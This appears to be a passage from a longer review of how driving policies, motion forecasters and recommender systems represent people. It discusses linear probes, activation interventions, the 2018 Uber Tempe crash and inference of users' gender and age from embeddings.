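Predicting that a car will keep its current speed and direction requires no information about drivers, so a human model should do better. Jeon and colleagues did not include this constant-speed baseline, but a rough calculation suggests it would be accurate. After one second, a car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared is only 1 metre from where constant speed would have taken it (½ × 2 × 1²). With cells 12.5 metres wide, this error would put the prediction in the wrong cell about 8% of the time. The clone's probes never reached an F1 score of 10%, so constant speed would very probably have beaten them by a wide margin.

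After four seconds, the same braking makes a difference of 16 metres, more than a whole cell. Information about what a driver is likely to do would be most valuable this far ahead, but the clone's gain was smallest at that point.

Beating the raw input doesn't imply beating physics either. If a car is at position x, with speed v and heading θ, then at constant speed its position along one axis after time t is

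x + vt cos θ.

Cornelisse and colleagues' recipe supplies speed (v) and heading (θ) as separate numbers. A linear probe on the raw input cannot multiply v by cos θ, but a neural network can learn to, so some of the self-play policy's gain may come from this multiplication. This explanation fits the clone less well, because the clone's input covers several moments, and a linear probe on that input could estimate a car's velocity from its changes in position.

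The low scores may also reflect the limits of the probes, as with the first probe of the Othello network. The probes found no sign that the policies represent anything beyond what physics would predict, but the results don't show that the policies represent less than that.

Jeon and colleagues list a "goal position" for each surrounding vehicle among the policies' inputs, but the label may be a mistake. The list has no entry for the vehicles' current positions, and the recipe from Cornelisse and colleagues includes other cars' relative positions but not their destinations. If the policies did receive other drivers' destinations, predicting those drivers' movements would be much easier than on a real road.

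### Empty roads and collisions

Jeon and colleagues removed vehicles at random from 10,000 new scenes. With every other vehicle gone, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their destinations. This suggests that the policies used other vehicles for more than avoiding them, since otherwise driving should have become easier. Performance fell less for policies trained on more data.

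The researchers conclude that the policies depend partly on other vehicles in a spurious way. Waymo's recordings contain few scenes with a single car, so an empty road may have been unfamiliar to the policies. The policies may also have learned to use traffic as a guide to where the road goes. They would then be using information about other vehicles, but would not need to predict what any driver will do.

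Jeon and colleagues then looked at what the probe predicted before collisions. For each cell of the grid, they compared the probability w that the probe gave it shortly before a crash with its average a over whole episodes, and calculated

(w − a)/a.

A high value near the car several seconds before impact would suggest that the network had anticipated the danger. The clone's signal stayed weak and scattered until about the last second, when the cells close to the car stood out. The self-play policy showed a similar pattern, but it had so few collisions that the researchers had to leave out many cells.

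One second before a crash, the other vehicle is usually already close, so even the late signal may not involve much prediction. But the test covers only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a policy anticipated a dangerous vehicle early and avoided it. A comparison with near misses would show whether early warning is missing in general or only before crashes.

Even the clone's collisions may not have involved human-driven cars. Jeon and colleagues distinguish simulations in which a single car drives from those in which all vehicles drive, which suggests that copies of the policy controlled the traffic. If so, the clone failed to anticipate copies of itself.

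### Changing the predicted position

Jeon and colleagues made their interventions in an early layer, where the network has a separate list of 128 numbers, gₒ, for each surrounding vehicle o. The probe that looks s seconds ahead has a list of weights wₗˢ for each cell l, and adding these weights to gₒ makes the probe more likely to choose that cell. The intervention does this for all the time horizons S at once:

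gₒ′ = gₒ + (α/|S|) Σₛ wₗˢ,

where |S| is the number of horizons and α sets the strength. This is the same kind of change that Karvonen made with the skill vector in chess. The researchers then ran the rest of the network and used another probe, on a later layer, to read where the policy's own car was heading.

In some scenes, they changed the prediction for another vehicle, for example by placing that vehicle in the car's path, and checked whether the decoded plan adapted. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction and checked whether the plan improved. They started with 100 scenes for each network and dropped unsuitable ones, such as those with no other vehicles.

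| Network | Plan adapted to an altered prediction | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 (61%) |
| Self-play policy | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 (63%) |

The clone's decoded plan changed route in 20 of 23 cases where it should have and slowed down in 4 of 5. It sped up in only 4 of 15, even when the researchers moved the car in front further ahead. The self-play policy sped up in 11 of 16 such cases.

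These results are good evidence that information about other vehicles affects the plan, but the percentages lack a proper control. Jeon and colleagues show a few examples in which they steered the prediction towards a random cell instead. The plan stayed the same in some of these and became a zigzag in one. They do not report how often random changes alter the plan, so it is unclear how much of the 61 to 64% depends on choosing the right cell.

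It is also unclear whether the plans respond to a forecast. A car that will be in a certain cell in one second is usually in or near that cell now, so the added weights probably also encode its present position, and the network may plan around the altered car as if it were already there. A better test would compare cars that have the same position and velocity but are about to do different things, such as turning and going straight, and add only the difference between their activations.

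The safer trajectories that Jeon and colleagues describe were also read from the network's activations. The probe estimates where the car will be over the next four seconds, and for the clone it does so fairly well, with an F1 score above 50%. But the two policies choose only one action at a time. Jeon and colleagues did not report whether the interventions changed those actions, and they did not let the car drive on to see whether it avoided a crash.

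### Networks that drive from camera images

The policies in these experiments receive a list of vehicles as input. Many newer planners take camera images instead, so they must first identify what is on the road.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied two driving planners, GTRS and iPad, which score possible paths and pick the best. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the planners' activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Several features responded to a car ahead, and they differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. In GTRS, these features had a much stronger effect on the collision scores of paths likely to hit that car, and GTRS uses those scores to choose its path.

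But the same features also affected the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the planner had learned that a car close in front often means a junction or a red light. This supports the suspicion that planners partly use other cars as clues about the road.

The researchers also switched off three features that seemed harmful and measured the paths GTRS then chose, a step Jeon and colleagues did not take. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, mostly because the car stayed on the road more reliably, though it made less progress. They picked these features for their broad effect on the scores, not because the features represented other drivers, so the improvement is little evidence about human modelling.

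Speed is a more basic test, because a network cannot predict a car's path without estimating the car's speed. Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, probed language models that accept images, including Alpamayo-1.5, a model specialised for driving. In the general models, probes could estimate the speed of the car carrying the camera with an average error of about 5 or 6 km/h, but they recovered the speed of another marked vehicle only weakly. Alpamayo-1.5 represented other vehicles' speeds better, which suggests that learning to drive helps, though its training included data derived from the test dataset.

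Winter and colleagues included a baseline that assumed the camera's own car would keep a constant speed. When they asked the general models how fast the car should be going three seconds later, even the best answers were, on average, 6.5 km/h further from the recorded speed than the baseline was.

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained linear probes to detect when a planner (UniAD, VAD or DriveTransformer) would crash, break a traffic rule or leave its route within two seconds. Given one moment shortly before a failure and one ordinary moment, the probes ranked the first as riskier 83 to 87% of the time. Separate probes for collisions with vehicles or pedestrians did so 80 to 83% of the time.

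This looks earlier than the last-second signal that Jeon and colleagues found, but the probes were predicting something different, the planner's own failure, and much of their warning came from the planner's representation of its own car. With false alarms limited to 5% of ordinary moments, the probe for DriveTransformer gave advance warning of 49.7% of failures. It caught 50.6% when retrained without the information about other road users, but only 31.0% when retrained without the information about the planner's own car.

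The designers gave the planners separate representations of other road users, so the results don't show whether planners would develop such representations on their own. The tests also took place in the CARLA simulator, where the other road users are not people.

### Probes for pedestrians

Jeon and colleagues probed only for vehicles, but Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) included pedestrians in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. They trained a planner on recorded driving, using images from a single front camera, and found features in its activations with a sparse autoencoder. They then used an AI tool to edit the images, adding a pedestrian to 145 scenes, adding a stop sign to 46 and changing a green light to red in 193. The planner's other inputs stayed the same, so any change in its features came from the edited image.

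If a feature represents a reason to stop, it should become more active when a pedestrian appears, and strengthening it should make the planner brake harder. The researchers compared these two effects for the features that responded most to each kind of scene edit. The directions matched in 61% of cases, where chance would give about 50%, and the correlation was only 0.17. These figures combine pedestrians with stop signs and red lights, so the evidence for pedestrians alone is even weaker. Some edits were also poor tests, such as one that put a pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path.

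The planner's features depended much more on its own car than on the scene. When the researchers paired images with different route instructions and recent motions, the instructions and motions alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the features.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) instead erases pedestrians from real camera images and compares the plans of six released driving policies before and after. This avoids the need to invent a believable pedestrian. But adding or removing someone can show only that their presence affects the plan. A policy could slow down for every pedestrian, much as it would for a traffic cone, without any information about where they are likely to go. To test for anticipation, researchers could keep the pedestrian in the same place and change only the cues to what they will do next, such as whether they are facing the road or looking at the car.

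## Forecasting what pedestrians and drivers will do

Many self-driving systems contain a forecaster, a component that predicts where other road users will go so that the car can plan around them. A forecaster is an explicit model of people, because engineers build it to predict them. They train it to predict positions, and it is unclear what else it learns, such as what a pedestrian wants or how one driver responds to another.

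### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The car was driving itself, with an operator on board to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and described how the car's software had predicted her path.

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It then predicted where the object would go from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.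 Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
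| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB's measurements imply that she covered roughly 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace of about 1.6 metres per second. A forecast that simply continued her movement, without assumptions about how cyclists and pedestrians behave, would probably have put her in the car's path seconds earlier. The software's assumptions are true of most cyclists and pedestrians most of the time, but here they overrode the evidence of where she was going.

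Uber could have known that the assumptions would sometimes fail. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" and that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. If that is right, an assumption about where people walk affected what the software recognised as well as what it predicted.

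Poor prediction was only one of several failures. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash. The software also delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, and it was designed not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the collision.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version. According to Uber, this version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. But the new version included other changes, so the rerun doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

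### How a modern forecaster works

Uber's engineers had specified how each class of road user would move, but modern forecasters learn this from recorded traffic. *Multi-modal Motion Prediction with Transformer-based Neural Network for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Mo and Lv, 2021) describes a network that predicts six possible paths for a road user over the next three seconds and gives each a probability. Its inputs are a map of the lanes and the positions, speeds and headings of that road user and its neighbours over the previous two seconds.

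Predicting a single path would not be enough. Suppose that 70% of drivers at a junction go straight and 30% turn right. If a network can predict only one path and is trained to minimise the squared distance from the real one, its best prediction is a weighted average of the two routes. That average may run across the pavement, where nobody drives.

*Recall to Predict* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) describes a forecaster that starts with a bank of physically possible paths. The network compares the recent movement of the road user being forecast and its neighbours with this bank and retrieves six candidates. It then adjusts them to fit the lanes and traffic lights, and gives each one a confidence. Engineers can inspect the six paths before adjustment to see which movements the forecasts started from.

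Training rewards the network for giving a high probability to what the person actually did. For each candidate path k and future moment t, the network outputs an expected position μ and a spread σ, which together define a bell curve. If k* is the candidate closest to the real path y, a common form of the loss is

loss = −log p(k*) − Σ_t log N(y_t; μ_{k*,t}, σ_{k*,t}),

where p(k*) is the confidence in that candidate and N is the height of the bell curve at the real position.

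At the junction, a network that gives the two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 pays an average of 0.61 on the first term. If it overstates the more common choice and gives 0.9 and 0.1, it pays 0.76. It therefore does best by matching how often people do each thing. The second term does something similar for the spread. Along one axis, and leaving out a constant, it equals

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ.

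If the network is typically wrong by 2 metres, the loss is 2.0 for a predicted spread of 1 metre, 1.2 for 2 metres and 1.5 for 4 metres.

This loss adjusts only the closest path, so the others can still cover different possibilities. Vivekanandan and colleagues add terms to keep the candidate paths varied, while Huang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a simpler penalty on distance.

The loss does not measure intentions, so training favors representing a driver's intention to turn only if doing so improves the network's predictions. The car's lane and speed may already provide most of the information needed for those predictions.

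Road users also react to one another, which separate forecasts can miss. Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap together, and each has a 50% chance of going first. Treating the two forecasts as independent implies a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait, although in practice one driver nearly always waits for the other.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe forecasters at Waymo that deal with this by predicting eight road users together. Much as a language model picks the next word, the network picks each road user's next small movement from a fixed list. Let a(m,t) be the movement of road user m at step t, and let S be the scene. The probability of a whole future is

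Π_t Π_m P(a(m,t) | everyone's movements before t, S).

Movements within a step are independent of one another, but each depends on what everyone did earlier. If one of two cars edges forward, the other becomes more likely to wait at the next step, about half a second later. The researchers sample many such futures and group them into a few representative ones. To do this well, a network has to learn how people respond to each other as well as how each one moves alone.

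### Larger forecasters and more driving

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 forecasters of different sizes, drawing on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The recordings included no autonomous driving. Each forecaster used five seconds of movement to predict the next eleven. The prediction loss fell smoothly as the computing budget C grew, and the researchers fitted it with

L(C) = aC^b + L∞,

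where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that more computing would not remove.

The cause of the floor is unclear, but Baniodeh and colleagues think it is more likely to be limited data, overlapping examples and basic inputs than a part of human movement that nobody can predict. The network received only each road user's position, heading and velocity, and the size of a box around them. The data did not include a pedestrian's glance at an oncoming car, so a larger network could learn about it only from its effect on how the person moved.

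The most efficient forecasters had about a fiftieth as many parameters as language models trained with the same computing budget. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving requires more spatial reasoning and less stored knowledge than language does. That would fit a forecaster that captures a good deal about how people move in traffic and little else about them. But they point out that most of the recorded driving is uneventful, such as going straight, so a network may need far more examples to learn the rarer and more revealing behaviour.

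A smaller experiment tested whether information about some drivers carries over to others. Forecasting models were trained on the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around Waymo's cars, but not on the paths of the cars themselves. The models still predicted those paths reasonably well, and they improved with more computing at a similar rate to models trained on them. Ten miles of data on other road users helped about as much as two to three miles of data on the car's own driving.

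This suggests that the networks learned something general about drivers. However, much of what drivers have in common comes from the road, and all the recordings came from the same fleet. Testing a forecaster on drivers in another country, or on unusually aggressive ones, would better show how much it has learned about drivers as opposed to streets.

The researchers also turned their forecasters into driving policies by briefly training them further with a route as input. This is the reverse of looking for predictions inside policies trained to drive, because the explicit human model came first. Forecasters trained with more computing produced policies that failed less often in simulation. A policy failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the improvement partly means that the policies drove more like people.

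These were research models tested on recordings and in simulation, so the results can't show how the software in Waymo's cars treats a pedestrian. Baniodeh and colleagues expect the gains to carry over to cars on the road because the best forecasters are small enough to respond quickly. The public account of Uber's system gives more detail about a forecaster in use, because investigators had the car's record of each prediction. But it describes a 2018 test system, with assumptions that Uber has since changed.

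### Reading motion from a forecaster's activations

*Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) used linear probes to examine what three forecasters, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR, represent about the road users whose paths they predict. The probes tested for classes of speed, acceleration and direction, and for agent type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist).

On Waymo's recordings, the speed probe for RedMotion was 94.5% accurate and the direction probe reached 80% early in training. Always guessing the most common class would have scored about 62% for speed and 49% for direction. Agent type was the easiest of the four probed properties to read, and accuracy for acceleration kept improving as training went on. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, with the same 1.1-second history, the speed probe scored 75.3%.

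These scores show that the networks keep the information in a readable form, but not that they inferred it. The networks receive past positions, orientation, speed and acceleration as inputs. Even without a label for agent type, speed alone would reveal a lot about it. Taş and Wagner give approximate average speeds of 12 metres per second for vehicles, 7 for cyclists and 1.5 for pedestrians. If speeds followed bell curves with the spreads they report, a cutoff at 3 metres per second would misclassify about 2% of pedestrians and 4% of vehicles. Parked cars would make this rule less accurate, but a network also receives their positions. A probe on the raw input, like the one Jeon and colleagues used for driving policies, would show how much the networks had added to it.

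Taş and Wagner also intervened using what they call control vectors. Like Karvonen's skill vector in chess, each vector captures the main difference in activations between two opposite classes, such as pedestrians and vehicles.

The pedestrian-to-vehicle vector was only 10.9 degrees from the low-to-high-speed vector and 6.8 degrees from the vector for slowing down to speeding up. Two random directions in the networks' 128-dimensional space would usually be close to 90 degrees apart. Changing a pedestrian into a vehicle was therefore almost the same as increasing speed in the network's representation. The method may exaggerate the similarity, because the speed and acceleration vectors were also only 11.5 degrees apart, even though the researchers found that their motion classes were not highly correlated. All three vectors may contain a large shared component. Either way, the pedestrian-to-vehicle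 vector provides no evidence that the network had a separate concept of a pedestrian.

The interventions show that the forecasters use the information. Adding the speed vector changed the predicted speed almost in proportion to the strength of the intervention. In one example, raising the speed also moved the predicted route so that it still followed the lanes. The direction vector had less regular effects. When the researchers used it to steer the forecast for a left-turning car strongly to the right, the forecaster predicted that the car would stand still.

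They then tested whether the speed vector could adapt a forecaster to a different driving style. They simulated slower drivers by stretching the first half of each recorded future path over the full time, which halved the speeds. On these drivers, the average error of RedMotion's closest candidate path was 3.27 metres. Subtracting enough of the speed vector to halve the forecast speeds reduced the error to 1.17 metres.

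The researchers describe such a shift as a change in how aggressively people drive. But they knew the size of the change in advance, and the artificial drivers differed from the originals only in speed. A cautious driver may also leave a larger gap or give up a right of way, and slowing every forecast by half would not predict those behaviors.

### Labels for what pedestrians want

Crossing-intention datasets add information that position data lacks. For Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE), human annotators watched video from a moving car and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross the road. A network trained on their answers learns to predict a judgement about the pedestrian's aim, while a forecaster trained on motion alone learns to predict only where the pedestrian goes.

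Pedestrians with different intentions can move identically. Suppose one person at the kerb is waiting for a car to pass so they can cross, and another is waiting for a bus. Both stand still, so a loss based on positions treats them the same way. If the car slows down, the first person may step into the road, while the second will probably stay where they are. Recorded movement depends partly on what the car did, so it may not show that a person wanted to cross if the car never gave them a chance.

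The labels, though, are annotators' inferences about what the pedestrian was thinking, based on the pedestrian's body, the street and, if the video is clear enough, the face. A network trained on these labels therefore models how people interpret other people, including any mistakes the annotators share. If annotators tend to think that anyone facing the road wants to cross, the network will learn that too.

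People also disagree about much simpler questions. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people watch each Waymo recording in a set and mark every road user that influenced the driver. Labelling causes is different from labelling intentions, but it takes a similar sort of judgement. Of the road users that anyone marked, most were marked by all five labellers, but 24% were marked by only one.

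A forecaster trained only on movement might still develop an implicit model of intention, since people who want to cross often behave differently beforehand. Researchers could check by training a probe on the forecaster's activations to predict the annotators' labels of intention, and comparing it with a probe given only the pedestrian's position, speed and heading. The strongest evidence would come from people who wanted to cross but didn't, because their intention isn't visible in their path.

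### Which road users a forecast depends on

Roelofs and colleagues used their labels to test whether forecasting models respond to the road users that affect a driver. If a parked car across the street had no effect on a driver, deleting it from the data should not change the forecast of that driver's path. On average, labellers marked only 13% of the road users in a scene as influencing the driver. To be cautious, the researchers counted a road user as relevant if even one labeller had marked it.

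They deleted different groups and measured how far the error of each forecast moved, either up or down. The error is the average distance between the real path and the closest of six predicted ones. These are averages across the forecasters they tested:

| Road users deleted | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 m |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 m |
| As many irrelevant ones as there were relevant ones | 0.051 m |
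| All stationary ones | 0.089 m |

Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by 25 to 38% of its original size, depending on the forecaster. But deleting relevant road users had almost three times as much effect as deleting the same number of irrelevant ones. The forecasters had evidently learned something about who matters to a driver, but they were also sensitive to many irrelevant road users, whose small effects added up.

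The average error rose much less than one might expect from these figures. For one forecaster, MultiPath++, it rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because the forecast improved in 43% of scenes. The researchers were surprised that deleting the relevant road users improved the forecast about as often.

The forecasts may have changed when road users were deleted because nearly empty scenes were rare in training, or because the networks had memorised coincidences, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. In some scenes, the forecast broke the rules of the road after the deletions, which suggests that the network had been using other vehicles to work out where it was possible to drive. Jeon and colleagues' driving policies seem to have used traffic in a similar way. Randomly leaving out stationary road users during training made one forecaster less sensitive to deletions and reduced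 its error. More training data also helped.

Traffic simulators have this problem too, because they use similar models to control the cars around a policy in training. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) proposes evaluating the simulators specifically on the road users that influence the test car.

In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) examined newer forecasters without relying on human labels. They gave each surrounding road user a Shapley value, which is the change in forecast error from adding that road user to the scene, averaged over every order of adding them. In a made-up example, a forecast has an error of 2.0 with no surrounding road users, 1.4 with only a pedestrian, 2.2 with only a parked car and 1.8 with both. Adding the pedestrian first changes the error by −0.6, and adding them second changes it by −0.4, so their value is −0.5. The parked car's value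 is +0.3. The two values add up to −0.2, the total change in error from including both.

Jost and colleagues found a similar pattern in real scenes. A few road users improved the forecast, and a larger number made it worse. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the forecasters did only slightly better with information about surrounding traffic than without it. Most of their accuracy must have come from the target's own movement and the road.

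A road user can count as harmful even when the forecast was sensible, because the researchers calculated the values by comparing forecasts with what happened. If a child near the road makes a driver more likely to slow down, but this driver doesn't, the child will count as harmful. Choosing only the helpful road users after seeing the outcome will therefore make a forecaster look better than it could be in practice.

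Two other results are harder to explain that way. Harmful effects were stronger in new scenes than in the training scenes, as one would expect if the network had memorised coincidences. When the researchers retrained the same forecaster from a different random start, it often relied on different road users. The versions should have agreed more if each had found the true influences on a driver. Adding a component that keeps only the information about neighbours that helps to predict the target made the forecasts more robust and often more accurate.

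Agreement between versions would not prove that they were right, however. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* makes this point about networks that choose a car's path, and it also applies to forecasters. A network can rely heavily and consistently on a coincidence that holds throughout its training data, and so appear to have found a cause. For instance, cars usually queue at red lights, so a forecaster could learn to use the queue, the light or both to predict that a driver will stop. Every retrained version might do the same. Researchers would have to separate the two, for example by keeping the light red and removing the queue, to find out what the forecaster had learned about why drivers stop.

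## User models inside recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which films, products or posts a person will choose. Unlike Pluribus, which learned poker without any record of human behaviour, it learns almost entirely from such records. It is an explicit model of people's tastes, just as a driving system's forecaster is an explicit model of how they move. But engineers often train it only on past choices, so any information it holds about a user's age, gender or family is implicit.

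### A rating from two vectors

Matrix factorisation, a long-established method of recommendation, gives each user and each item a short list of numbers. Researchers call the user's list a user vector, or user embedding. In a simple version of the method that Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) describe in *Recommending with an Agenda*, user i has the vector uᵢ, item j has the vector vⱼ, and the predicted rating is

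r̂ᵢⱼ = m + uᵢ · vⱼ.

Here m is the average rating, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Training looks for the vectors that minimise

Σ (rᵢⱼ − r̂ᵢⱼ)² + λ Σ |uᵢ|² + μ Σ |vⱼ|²,

where the first sum covers only the ratings that people have actually given. The other two sums penalise large numbers, which stops the vectors from fitting a handful of ratings too closely.

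One common way to find the vectors is to start with random numbers and go through the ratings one at a time. If e is the actual rating minus the predicted one, each step makes two small changes of size η:

uᵢ ← uᵢ + η(e vⱼ − λuᵢ)

vⱼ ← vⱼ + η(e uᵢ − μvⱼ)

When someone likes a film more than predicted, the system moves their vector and the film's vector towards each other, without anyone deciding what the numbers in them should represent.

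Suppose four people rate four films, and m is 3. The system never receives their ages.

| User | Age | Old comedy | Old drama | New comedy | New drama | User vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 64 | 5 | 3 | 3 | not seen | (1, 1) |
| Ben | 67 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | (1, −1) |
| Cara | 23 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | (−1, 1) |
| Dev | 26 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | (−1, −1) |

If the film vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), in the same order, the products match every rating exactly. The system predicts that Ana would rate the new drama 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The first number in each user vector measures a taste for old films, and the second a taste for comedy. The first number also separates the people in their sixties from those in their twenties, so a linear probe could predict each person's age group from their vector.

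Training could equally produce vectors in which neither number alone corresponds to age, because rotating all the vectors by the same angle leaves their dot products unchanged. A probe would still find the direction that separates the two groups.

Now suppose that Eli, who is 25, gives the same ratings as Ana. Once the film vectors are fixed, the best user vector depends only on the ratings:

u = (VᵀV + λI)⁻¹ Vᵀ(r − m),

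where r lists the person's ratings, the rows of V are the vectors of the films they rated, and I is the identity matrix. Eli therefore gets Ana's vector, and the probe puts him in his sixties. A user vector of this kind can't contain anything about age that the ratings don't already reveal.

### Reading age, gender and parenthood

In a 2013 paper, Bhagat and colleagues cite their earlier finding that film ratings alone predict a user's gender with about 80% accuracy, and they present a recommender that deliberately tries to infer gender. It uses ratings from users who disclose their gender to learn how differently men and women rate each film. It then asks a new user to rate the films that best indicate gender, on the pretext of learning their taste. After ten ratings, its guesses were 3 to 20% more accurate than those of other methods, depending on the dataset, and its recommendations were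 no worse. This recommender's model of gender is explicit, because the designers included gender in the training data.

In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018), Resheff, Elazar and colleagues tested whether a recommender picks up information such as users' gender and age when nobody enters it. They used about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people on the website MovieLens. Their recommender learned user and film vectors by ranking films for each person, with no information about who the person was. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict gender and age from the user vectors.

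With 50 numbers in each vector, the classifier identified gender correctly for 77.8% of users, compared with 71.7% for always guessing "male". The classifier chose the correct age bracket out of seven for 44.9% of users, compared with 34.7% for always guessing the most common bracket. With ten numbers in each vector, it was correct for 77.0% of users on gender and 41.3% on age.

The recommender had therefore kept information about age and gender without being trained to. But the gender score is slightly below the 80% that classifiers can reach from the ratings directly. If the two figures are comparable, the vectors preserved most of what the ratings reveal about gender and added nothing. Garg's standard for chatbots requires a probe to beat a simple reading of the input. By that standard, this result is not evidence that the system inferred anything about gender.

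Resheff and colleagues also prove that some leakage is unavoidable under certain conditions. Let v be whether a user likes an item, v̂ the system's prediction, and d a trait such as gender. H(v | d) is the uncertainty about v that remains once the trait is known. If

I(v; v̂) > H(v | d),

then I(v̂; d) > 0, so the predictions must carry some information about the trait. To see why, suppose they carried none. The information about v from the trait and from the prediction would then at least add up, and the condition would make the total larger than H(v), which is impossible. The system calculates its predictions from the user vector, so the vector must contain at least as much information about the trait as they do.

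The researchers conclude from a theorem that any meaningful recommender leaks traits in this way, but the measured leak is much better evidence, because the theorem's condition is very demanding. Suppose that half the users are men, and that 60% of men and 40% of women like a certain film. The uncertainty about whether a user likes it is 1 bit, and knowing their gender reduces it only to 0.97 bits. In this case, the theorem applies only to a recommender that removes more than 97% of the uncertainty. The recommender that Resheff and colleagues built included the next film a person watched in its top ten suggestions for only about 3% of users.

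Purchases can reveal more personal facts than film choices. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon (2026) analysed 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 American consumers who also answered a survey about events in their lives. They counted how often each person bought from each of 1,864 categories over six months and compressed each person's counts into 128 numbers with a form of matrix factorisation.

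A sparse autoencoder split these vectors into features, as in the studies of driving planners. A language model gave each feature a name, such as "Premium Dog Food Buyers", based on the purchases of the people for whom it was most active. To find new parents, the researchers had another language model pick the features whose names fit that description, then ranked everyone by those features.

Researchers ranked people separately by how likely they were to be new parents and to have recently moved home. Averaged across the two groups, the people ranked highest were 5.3 times as likely to fit the description as people picked at random. More than a fifth of the people tested had moved, so the figure for movers can't be higher than about 4.7, and the figure for new parents must be at least 5.9. Only 226 of the 4,373 people tested had become parents that year, so at least 30% of the 226 ranked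 most likely to be new parents were.

No one had given the system this information, but it may do little more than restate what people bought. The vectors covered the period after the child arrived, so they probably reflected purchases of baby products more than any subtler sign. The method works for events that change a person's shopping. Kozaczuk and colleagues left out events such as divorce and changing jobs, either because too few people reported them or because they didn't affect which categories people bought from.

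### What the recommendations give away

A stranger can't usually see a user vector, but might see a list of recommendations on someone's screen. Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, trained a classifier to predict users' gender from such lists, without giving it anything from inside the recommender. From lists of 50 films, it scored 0.496 on the MovieLens data, compared with 0.419 for always guessing the larger group. They describe this as a weak but consistent signal.

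The result for gender may not reflect any signal. The measure averages the F1 scores for men and women, and always guessing "man" scores zero for women. Ignoring the lists and randomly guessing "man" 72% of the time would score about 0.50.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, ran a similar test with lists of 20 films from a more modern recommender. They varied how much an outsider knew. In every case, the outsider also had the gender and age of some other users to learn from. These are the best results on MovieLens:

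| Information used | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the largest group | 71.7% | 34.7% |
| Lists alone | 71.0% | 35.0% |
| Lists and the recommender's film vectors | 73.8% | 37.3% |
| Lists and the text of film titles | 73.9% | 41.2% |
| Lists, titles and other users' viewing records | 76.4% | 46.5% |

With the lists alone, the outsider did no better than by guessing the largest group. Knowing which films were alike improved the outsider's guesses, and records of what other people had watched improved them further. With all this information, the outsider did about as well as Resheff and colleagues did from the user vectors, although the recommenders differed. A recommendation list can evidently reveal much of what a user vector does, but only to someone who already knows a lot about how other people choose films.

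The obvious defence is to add noise. Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, found that mixing random items into the lists made gender harder to infer but also made the recommendations worse. Shuffling a list also made gender slightly harder to infer, so the order of the items must carry a little information about it.

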